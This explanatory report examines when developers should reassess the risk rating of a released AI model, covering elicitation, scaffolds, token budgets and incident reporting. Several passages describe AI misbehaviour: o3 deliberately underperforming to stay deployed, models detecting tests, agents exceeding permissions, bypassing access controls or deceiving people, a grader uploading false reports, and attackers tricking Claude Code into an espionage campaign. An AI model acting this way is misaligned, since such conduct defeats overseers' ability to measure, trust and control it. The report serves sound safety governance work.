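# When to Reopen the Risk Classification of a Deployed AI Model

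## What is a deployed model's risk classification, and what does reopening it mean?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of current ability, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests whether it could help somebody do very serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The results inform the model's risk classification, or rating, which is a formal judgement by the developer or an authority of how dangerous the model is. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs to limit harm. These can include training it to refuse some requests, filtering its output, restricting who can use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves) from theft.

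A developer makes this judgement at one moment, with the tests it has then. People then use the model for months or years. They find better ways to draw out its abilities, connect it to new tools and look for gaps in the filters, so the rating can become wrong even if the weights stay the same. Reopening a rating means starting a new assessment of the model after its release. Developers have little settled practice to follow. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. They found wide agreement that somebody should do this monitoring, but the methods and even the vocabulary were still "nascent".

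### How a developer rates a model before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version of the procedure in detail. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, so these ratings leave out most everyday chatbot failures.

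In each area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the work without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and while it is still developing a model rated Critical.

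OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report lists how harm could occur, the safeguard against each possibility, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also matches thresholds to protective measures, and it adds published Risk Reports that estimate the overall risk from the company's models.

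A model's test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out its best performance. The methods they use, called elicitation, include careful prompting, extra training on a narrow task (fine-tuning), and more computing time. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can act as an agent. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best scaffolding then available, because a determined attacker would want the same. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic (2026) records in the published history of its policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year fell short of the company's own standards. They lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several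 attempts. The company thought this was unlikely to have caused a large underestimate of the models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company classified the cybersecurity risk of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

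Two days later OpenAI released it. OpenAI could deploy the model despite the scheme's most severe rating because the decision also depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the model was released, lists the measures tied to the rating, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company and automatic monitoring of its tool use outside the company.

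Test scores alone do not settle the rating either. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rating like this is already a close call at release, and fairly modest new evidence could change it.

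### Capability, propensity and remaining risk

People may mean any of three things by a model's "risk". Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. Remaining risk is the harm still expected with safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. By that definition, a capability is a source of risk, and how much risk it produces depends on who can access it and what could prevent the harm.

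The measures can diverge widely, as they did for Astra. Its cyber capability was the highest OpenAI had recorded, but it had a lower measured propensity to break rules than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger safeguards. In one test, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security systems instead of the assigned target. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, while Sol refused 59%. A "Critical" rating alone reflects only Astra's capability and omits its improvement on the other two measures.

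The propensity measurements deserve the least trust of these. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, relays the company's finding that the model showed more signs of such awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A score of zero on a trap is therefore good evidence of how a model behaves in traps but weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

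The ratings also come in several kinds. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings each describe a model's capability in a single area. The passage Mowshowitz quotes rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's Risk Reports instead give a level of overall risk that takes protective measures into account. A new jailbreak could therefore overturn a rating of overall risk without affecting a capability rating.

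An invented example shows how all three can change while the weights stay the same. A developer releases a coding assistant in January, having rated its cyber ability below the High threshold, and never changes the weights. In March somebody writes scaffolding that lets the assistant run its own code, read the errors and try again two hundred times, and it starts to find security flaws that it missed in the January tests. Its capability has risen, even if the ability was in the weights all along and only the testers' knowledge has changed, because a threshold describes what people can accomplish with a model. OpenAI, for example, words one of its Critical thresholds for cybersecurity in terms of a "tool-augmented model".

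In May, a customer leaves the same assistant working overnight with instructions to finish the job whatever happens. When it gets stuck, it starts using passwords it has no permission to use. The January testers didn't see this behavior because they never ran the assistant that way, so the estimate of its propensity to misbehave has to change. In July, a trick for getting past its refusals spreads on a web forum. The assistant is no more capable or inclined to misbehave than it was in June, but the remaining risk has gone up. A week later, the developer blocks the trick and the risk falls again.

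The July episode has a real counterpart. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The versions shared one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but had different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the external filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every version with the full safeguards refused them throughout. Safeguards can also be weaker in operation than in design. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against help with bioweapons were off for about eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors. Any estimate of the remaining risk that assumed the filters covered those chats would have been wrong from the start.

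### From signal to action

The path from new information to a response has four steps. The first is a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed risk and is strong enough to deserve checking, but is not yet proof. Second, the developer or regulator reopens the rating and assesses the model again. Third, it either changes the classification, which is called re-rating, or keeps it. The last step is the response, which may be tighter filters, narrower access, withdrawal of the model, or a decision to leave everything as it is.

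Suppose the signal about the coding assistant is a March blog post by the author of the new scaffolding. The developer reruns its January tests with that scaffolding. The scores rise but stay below the High threshold, so the rating doesn't change. The developer has reopened the classification without changing it, which was still useful because it now knows how far the scores are from the threshold. It might also decide to monitor cyber requests more closely. Developers can act before a formal finding too. OpenAI, for example, plans to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

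Reopening a classification should be kept distinct from changing it. If everyone took a new assessment as an admission that the model was more dangerous than its developer had said, developers would have a motive not to reassess their models.

Ratings can also go down. OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect ExploitBench score because the model might have seen the test material before. A developer that discovered such a leak after release would have grounds to think it had rated a model too high. Better safeguards can lower the remaining risk without any change in capability. The published change that drew the most notice in 2026 was an increase. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those acting on aims their developers never intended) in high-stakes settings from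 "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That estimate is broad, so it doesn't clearly show one released model changing category.

A model's risk classification can change because its developer revised the criteria, even if the model is no more or less dangerous than before. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

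### The comparison with drugs

Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug tests it on people in stages, usually ending with trials on several hundred to a few thousand patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, knowing that the trials were too small to reveal every risk. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be around a hundred cases.

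An approved drug comes with a label, the official prescribing information, which sets out the approved uses and doses, who should not take the drug, and its known harms. The FDA's strongest safety warning is the boxed warning, which appears inside a border at the top of the label, where doctors are unlikely to miss it.

The drug then goes into general use, and the FDA monitors its effects, largely through adverse event reports. These describe harm that patients suffered after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. For example, a doctor may report that a 70-year-old man had a heart attack a week after starting a new tablet. The agency looks for patterns in these reports and can order further studies. It may then leave the label alone, add a warning, restrict who can obtain the drug, or withdraw its approval. It can also remove a warning. In 2016 it removed the boxed warning about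 psychiatric effects from varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and a released AI model's weights can too, while knowledge about each grows. In both cases, someone gave permission based on tests that were smaller and more controlled than later use. Patients take drugs in combinations that no trial included, and users put models into software that did not exist when testing ended. Trials correspond roughly to dangerous-capability tests, and adverse event reports to misuse reports, which are accounts of someone using a model to do harm. A drug's label, which states its known dangers and conditions of use, is the closest equivalent to a model's risk rating and the safeguards that depend on it.

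Regulators and developers also face the same two mistakes. If they wait for proof, people may be harmed in the meantime. A false alarm is a signal that prompts reassessment or action although the suspected risk is not real. If they act on one, patients lose a useful medicine, or legitimate users lose a useful model. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack.

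## How much can new elicitation methods and scaffolding add to a model already released?

The hypothetical coding assistant found more security flaws in March than in January because somebody had written better software around it. Researchers have measured the same effect in real models, and its size varies widely. A new scaffold nearly doubled the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on one test, but on another the model did no better with it than with a very simple scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the best score anyone could get from the same weights. The full gap is unknown because nobody has tried every method on any model, but testers find part of it whenever a later attempt scores higher.

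### Why a later test can score higher

The first test may have shown less than the model could do. An agent can fail because its scaffold expects commands in a format the model handles badly, or because the model refuses halfway through. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations to tool-use errors. It also reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found they had underestimated models on a cyber test because the models had refused or stopped engaging with the task in some runs. A rating based on such a test was already wrong when the developer issued it. Users have had the more capable model all along, so the developer should review past usage records as well as tighten the safeguards.

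A score can also rise because the software around the model has improved. In that case the January rating was right at the time but went out of date when the new scaffold became available. The model then needs a new rating, and the developer doesn't control when outsiders will publish the next scaffold.

A model may also score higher on a later test because the testers used more inference compute, letting it work longer or try more times. They usually measure this compute in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The old score may still be accurate for the smaller compute budget, but the old rating was wrong if people who might do harm could have afforded the larger budget. A rating that was right at first can also become wrong as computing gets cheaper.

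Before looking for any of these causes, a developer should check that the test hasn't changed. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with more tasks and different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 121, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the new software. GPT-5's new figure may well be the better one, but the 55% rise is not evidence that anyone had found a new way to use the model. To show that, testers have to run the old and new methods on the same tasks.

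### Compute-equivalent gain

The first broad attempt to measure these improvements dates from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they converted every gain into a common unit, training compute. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique. They estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would have needed for the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio:

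CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

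Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The cost of running the model varied more. A scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 write code, test it, and go back to try another approach. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on a programming benchmark, even though GPT-4 had used roughly ten times as much training compute. However, each problem took about 80 times as much inference compute as a direct answer.

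These ratios are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they used may favour tests on which a technique does well. The ratio also becomes enormous when extra training barely helps. Their formula gave one mathematics model a gain of 1.2 million on a single test, and they found some of these estimates implausibly high. The ratio is often meaningless for agents, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code however much compute went into its training. This is a serious limitation because the most worrying tests now involve agents.

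The survey's numbers don't transfer to current models either. Developers have since trained some of these techniques into the models they release, especially step-by-step reasoning, so outsiders can't get the same gain by adding them again. The survey's finding that spending a little on improving a model can substitute for spending far more on training still holds, and a great many organisations that can't afford to train a frontier model can afford to improve one.

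### What an outsider can do, and at what price

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much someone with a small budget could improve an AI hacking agent. They used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a total rental cost of less than $36. They had no help from a stronger model or an expert. The tasks were puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The agent initially solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on a single attempt, and the researchers improved on that baseline by more than 40% within the budget. The model is old and the puzzles are easy, so the result is better evidence of how cheap the methods are than of how much they would add to a frontier model.

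The researchers' most effective method was prompting, which changes only the text that goes into the model. After each failure, the model read the record of what it had tried and rewrote its own instructions for the next attempt. This added one step per attempt and required no skill from the user. Prompting techniques spread quickly because they are so easy to use, but a developer can also check a new one with less effort than any other kind of method.

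Fine-tuning changes the weights of a copy of the model. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 runs in which it had succeeded on practice puzzles, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Longer training made its answers less varied, which is a drawback for somebody who plans to make many attempts. Small open models trained specifically to persuade people can rival much larger and more expensive ones, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). An outsider needs either the weights or the developer's fine-tuning service, so the developers of most closed models can decide who fine-tunes them.

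Repeated sampling leaves the model alone and runs it many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If its attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same obstacle often makes all of them fail, and Wei and colleagues found that each additional attempt added less than the one before. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success and to fail without consequences. Someone trying to break into a file on their own computer can do both, but someone guessing at a login page that locks the account after a few errors has to get it right almost at once. Repeated attempts suit hacking because a successful break-in is obvious. They suit biology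 much less, since a novice with 30 different laboratory protocols has no easy way to find out which one works.

Tools let a model do things it otherwise could not. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent from 2023 that combined several copies of GPT-4 with laboratory robots, planned chemical experiments from a single instruction, and synthesised several substances. The software for such a system is nearly free, but the robots require a laboratory. If the original test left out a tool, the score may be no guide to what the model can do with it. The developer then needs new tasks, because rerunning the old ones would miss the new ability.

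### One model under different scaffolds

The simplest agent scaffold, known as ReAct, is a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. More elaborate scaffolds make the model write a plan first, summarise its progress so that it doesn't lose track, or divide the work among several copies. An outsider can often download a scaffold for free and pay only for the tokens.

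CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the benchmark's public leaderboard, describes what happened when researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the team's standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents.

| Model | Team's scaffold | Claude Code |
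|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team then found that it had marked some correct answers wrong, and fixing this raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the total gain and the grading for 17. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the full run with Claude Code cost $87, while the runs that scored 42% cost between $153 and $169. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop for Opus 4.1 could be partly noise, but a 36-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

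In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with preregistered hypotheses. He tested five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning, giving each model three attempts at every question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best, excluding runs spoiled by a technical fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's best and worst scores differed by only 6 points.

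Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. The Claude models fit this expectation on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable model gained the most from scaffolding. The ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the tools may account for some of the 28 points.

One of the three scaffolds was a small team of agents in which one copy of the model planned, one acted and one reviewed. Compared with ReAct, it raised the three Claude models' scores on the harder questions by 19 to 28 points. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were too small to distinguish from zero. The cost would hardly deter anyone from trying, since the most expensive combination of model and scaffold on the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the team, cost $1.20 per correct answer, and the cheapest cost 23 cents. Attackers already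 build such systems. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, describes operators who built a framework for coordinating attacks around a commercial coding agent and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for those two commercial scaffolds over METR's own simpler ones. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but in METR's resampled results for the same model, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, about as often as it lost. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's usual scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of resamples.

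The most likely explanation is that the two teams started with scaffolds of different quality. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and fixes spurious failures before it starts measuring. The CORE-Bench team used one scaffold for every model, and it suspects that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. The two tests contain different tasks, so comparing them can't confirm the explanation. But if it is right, a large gain from a new scaffold is usually a sign that the first test was poor, and a developer that tested carefully should expect a much smaller gain.

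### More tokens, higher scores

The evidence that more inference compute improves performance is more consistent, at least for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how the institute and the security firm Irregular reran some of their private tests with far larger token budgets than usual. Models released before November 2025 did better with the larger budgets, and those released that month improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

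AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. That increase is a little over four and a half doublings, at about 5.4 points each. By the same rule, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. Large gains therefore take relatively few tokens at first but soon require many more, so it matters how many tokens the original test allowed.

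AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and on a smaller industrial system, where it takes seven. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the attack. Performance on the industrial system remained poor, and the best result was three steps.

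AISI's later *More compute, more capability* expressed the difference as a time horizon, this time for tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a human would take. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens succeeded on one simulated network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

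AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million cap for its routine measurements. It says that without the cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon, and that the cap and a simple scaffold let it compare models. This setup is sensible for tracking progress, but the figures it produces are too low to support a judgement that a model is safe to release.

Larger compute budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares offensive and defensive security tasks by working out how completed runs would have scored under a lower limit. Success on the offensive puzzles rose with the budget, though unevenly. On the defensive tasks, which asked agents to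 investigate attacks, larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement. If that result holds up on other tests, extra compute will help attackers more than defenders.

METR found a limit in software work too. When it quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 32 million, the estimated time horizon barely changed. A developer can't assume that ratings for different areas of risk are equally sensitive to the token budget.

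### When a model recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, but it may also hold back on a capability test, which makes it look weaker than it is. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites tests by the research organisation Apollo in which o3 deliberately did badly on scientific questions to remain in deployment.

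Nobody knows how often models deliberately underperform outside tests designed to provoke it. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and reported in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. The search could catch only what a model wrote down, and it covered models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of being tested, so those records are a weaker guide to current models.

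A larger budget or a better scaffold won't necessarily correct this error, since a model that is holding back can do so for 50 million tokens as easily as for two million. Fine-tuning is more promising, because training on successful attempts pushes a model towards its real ability. Tasks that resemble ordinary use so closely that the model can't tell it is being tested are also promising. If either method produces a much higher score than the original test, the old rating was too low from the start, and the developer should doubt every other score it obtained from that model using the original method.

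### Will newer models make the old ones irrelevant?

A reasonable objection to retesting is that new models arrive every few months and are better at almost everything, so an attacker who wants a more capable system has little reason to spend weeks improving an old one. Results from AISI's simulated corporate network support this. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Even with the largest gain AISI saw from a tenfold increase in token budget, GPT-4o would have reached only 2.7. Retesting it in 2026 for dangerous hacking ability would have been a waste of time.

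The objection is weaker over shorter periods. AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplied the horizon by seven, which is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at that rate. If a developer tests a model with the smaller budget, a user who allows it 50 million tokens may therefore get performance that the developer would expect, based on its tests, only from a model released about a year later.

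Scaffolds have sometimes had a similar effect. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds added almost 40% to the success rate of the best model in late 2024. Historically, even the strongest new model in a basic scaffold performed worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed by AISI's latest tests, though the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

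Another problem with the objection is that a model that crosses a capability threshold needs the stronger safeguards whether or not a better model exists. An old model may also be much easier to misuse than its successor. AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An attacker could well prefer a slightly weaker model with poor filters to a stronger one that keeps refusing. Cheap models that companies have built into thousands of products also tend to stay in use long after more capable models are released.

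Open-weight models are the clearest exception. Their developers can't recall them, users can remove their safeguards, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them or run them as often as they like without being monitored. Attackers can therefore take full advantage of better elicitation methods. In late 2025 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. By August 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help was no longer limited to a few closed models.

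Retesting an old closed model is also less valuable once a freely available model can do the same thing, because restricting the closed one then prevents little harm. So the objection holds for a closed model that few people use and that open models have already matched, but not for a recent closed model close to a threshold or for any capable open-weight model still in circulation.

### Retesting one model or all of them

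A developer that finds a fault in its original test, such as refusals or badly formatted commands that lowered a score, should retest only the models that went through the same setup. If a model shows signs of sandbagging, the developer should retest it and possibly others from the same training process, but needn't retest the rest.

A new scaffold justifies retesting the family of models it suits. Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 a great deal and may have hurt Opus 4.1, and Starace's team of agents helped only the Claude models. A developer can't assume that a result on a competitor's model will or won't carry over to its own, but it can find out by trying the scaffold on a sample of tasks. A published fine-tune that improves a dangerous skill in an open-weight model is a reason to retest that model and closely related models.

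Some advances are general enough to affect every rating in an area. A steep fall in token prices lets everyone afford larger token budgets. Techniques such as compaction, which condenses the record of earlier steps, let many kinds of agents work for longer. AISI used compaction to make its 50-million-token runs possible. A new tool can also affect every rating if it makes possible a kind of task the original tests never included.

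Even then, a developer needn't retest every model at once. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks per model, although the computing can be cheap. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 80 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $8,000. The first models to retest are those that are widely used or have open weights, and whose scores were near a threshold and still rising when the original test ended. Small improvements can also add up without any one of them being noticed, which is an argument for retesting on a fixed schedule as well as in response to these triggers. Anthropic formerly had such a schedule, with retests every six months.

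Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, meaning that a developer would apply the stronger safeguards somewhat below the dangerous capability level to leave room for later improvements in elicitation. AISI's curves could help a developer choose the size of the buffer. Suppose a model scores 20% on a cyber test, the threshold is 35%, and each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points. Three doublings, or eight times the budget, should be enough to reach the threshold. An attacker who can afford eight times the tester's spending could already reach it, and one with the tester's budget could do so once prices fall to an eighth. AISI is still working on methods for predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, so a developer should use a calculation like this only to decide when to retest, and should base the rating on the new test.

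## What can misuse and incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Misuse and incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal dangers that retesting misses because testers didn't think to try the methods involved. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something its rating assumed it couldn't. Reports are much less useful for judging how often harm happens, because many cases are never detected or reported and developers seldom publish how much people use each model.

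### Who sees an incident, and who has reason to report it

The developer of a closed model can usually see more of its misuse than anyone else, because requests pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic's threat-intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude and publishes some of its findings. Publishing helps other companies defend themselves and shows customers and governments that Anthropic is looking for misuse. It is also awkward, because it discloses that the safeguards failed for a while in every case. Such reports cover only the misuse a developer has detected in its own products. They leave out what the same people did with other companies' models, and nobody monitors what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

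Developers also list incidents in which an AI agent took unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, explained how the company would voluntarily disclose such cases and described six of them. By mid-October, its disclosures page listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has records of what its agents did, but it chooses which cases to list and can list only those it notices. Four incidents from June appeared on the page in October, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

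Automated checks can miss these incidents too. In one of the four, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website, and the model grading its work still marked some of its answers correct. In the most recent incident on the list, from 6 October, a grader model tried to upload false reports of its findings.

Victims see the damage but often can't tell that AI was involved, let alone which model. They may want help or compensation, but admitting to a break-in can be embarrassing and expensive.

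Outside researchers and journalists have more reason than a developer to publish what it would prefer to keep quiet, but they see only what an agent does in public. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents reportedly made to a German coding wiki from mid-May 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to others it had shared. Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Leaving out repeat cases may be reasonable in a list meant to show the variety of misbehaviour, but the list then can't show how common each kind is.

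METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody to some degree. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, but an agent that did so would be much less likely to be included.

Public databases bring such accounts together. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-governmental project, groups press reports by event. According to the AI Incident Database, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from the news. One OECD entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), covers about four hours in which users had trouble uploading files, with no harm beyond inconvenience.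 A total that counts this outage and a break-in as one incident each is little use for judging danger. Databases that depend on the news also omit incidents that journalists don't report.

Even a report of a serious incident rarely contains enough information to establish the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. It gives the example of an agent that changed the settings on a user's machine and left it unusable. The model may have behaved recklessly, or the user may have given it permissions that no agent should have. Reckless behavior might mean the model needs a new rating, while excessive permissions only need to be tightened. A news story usually doesn't include enough detail to show which happened.

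### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

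Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

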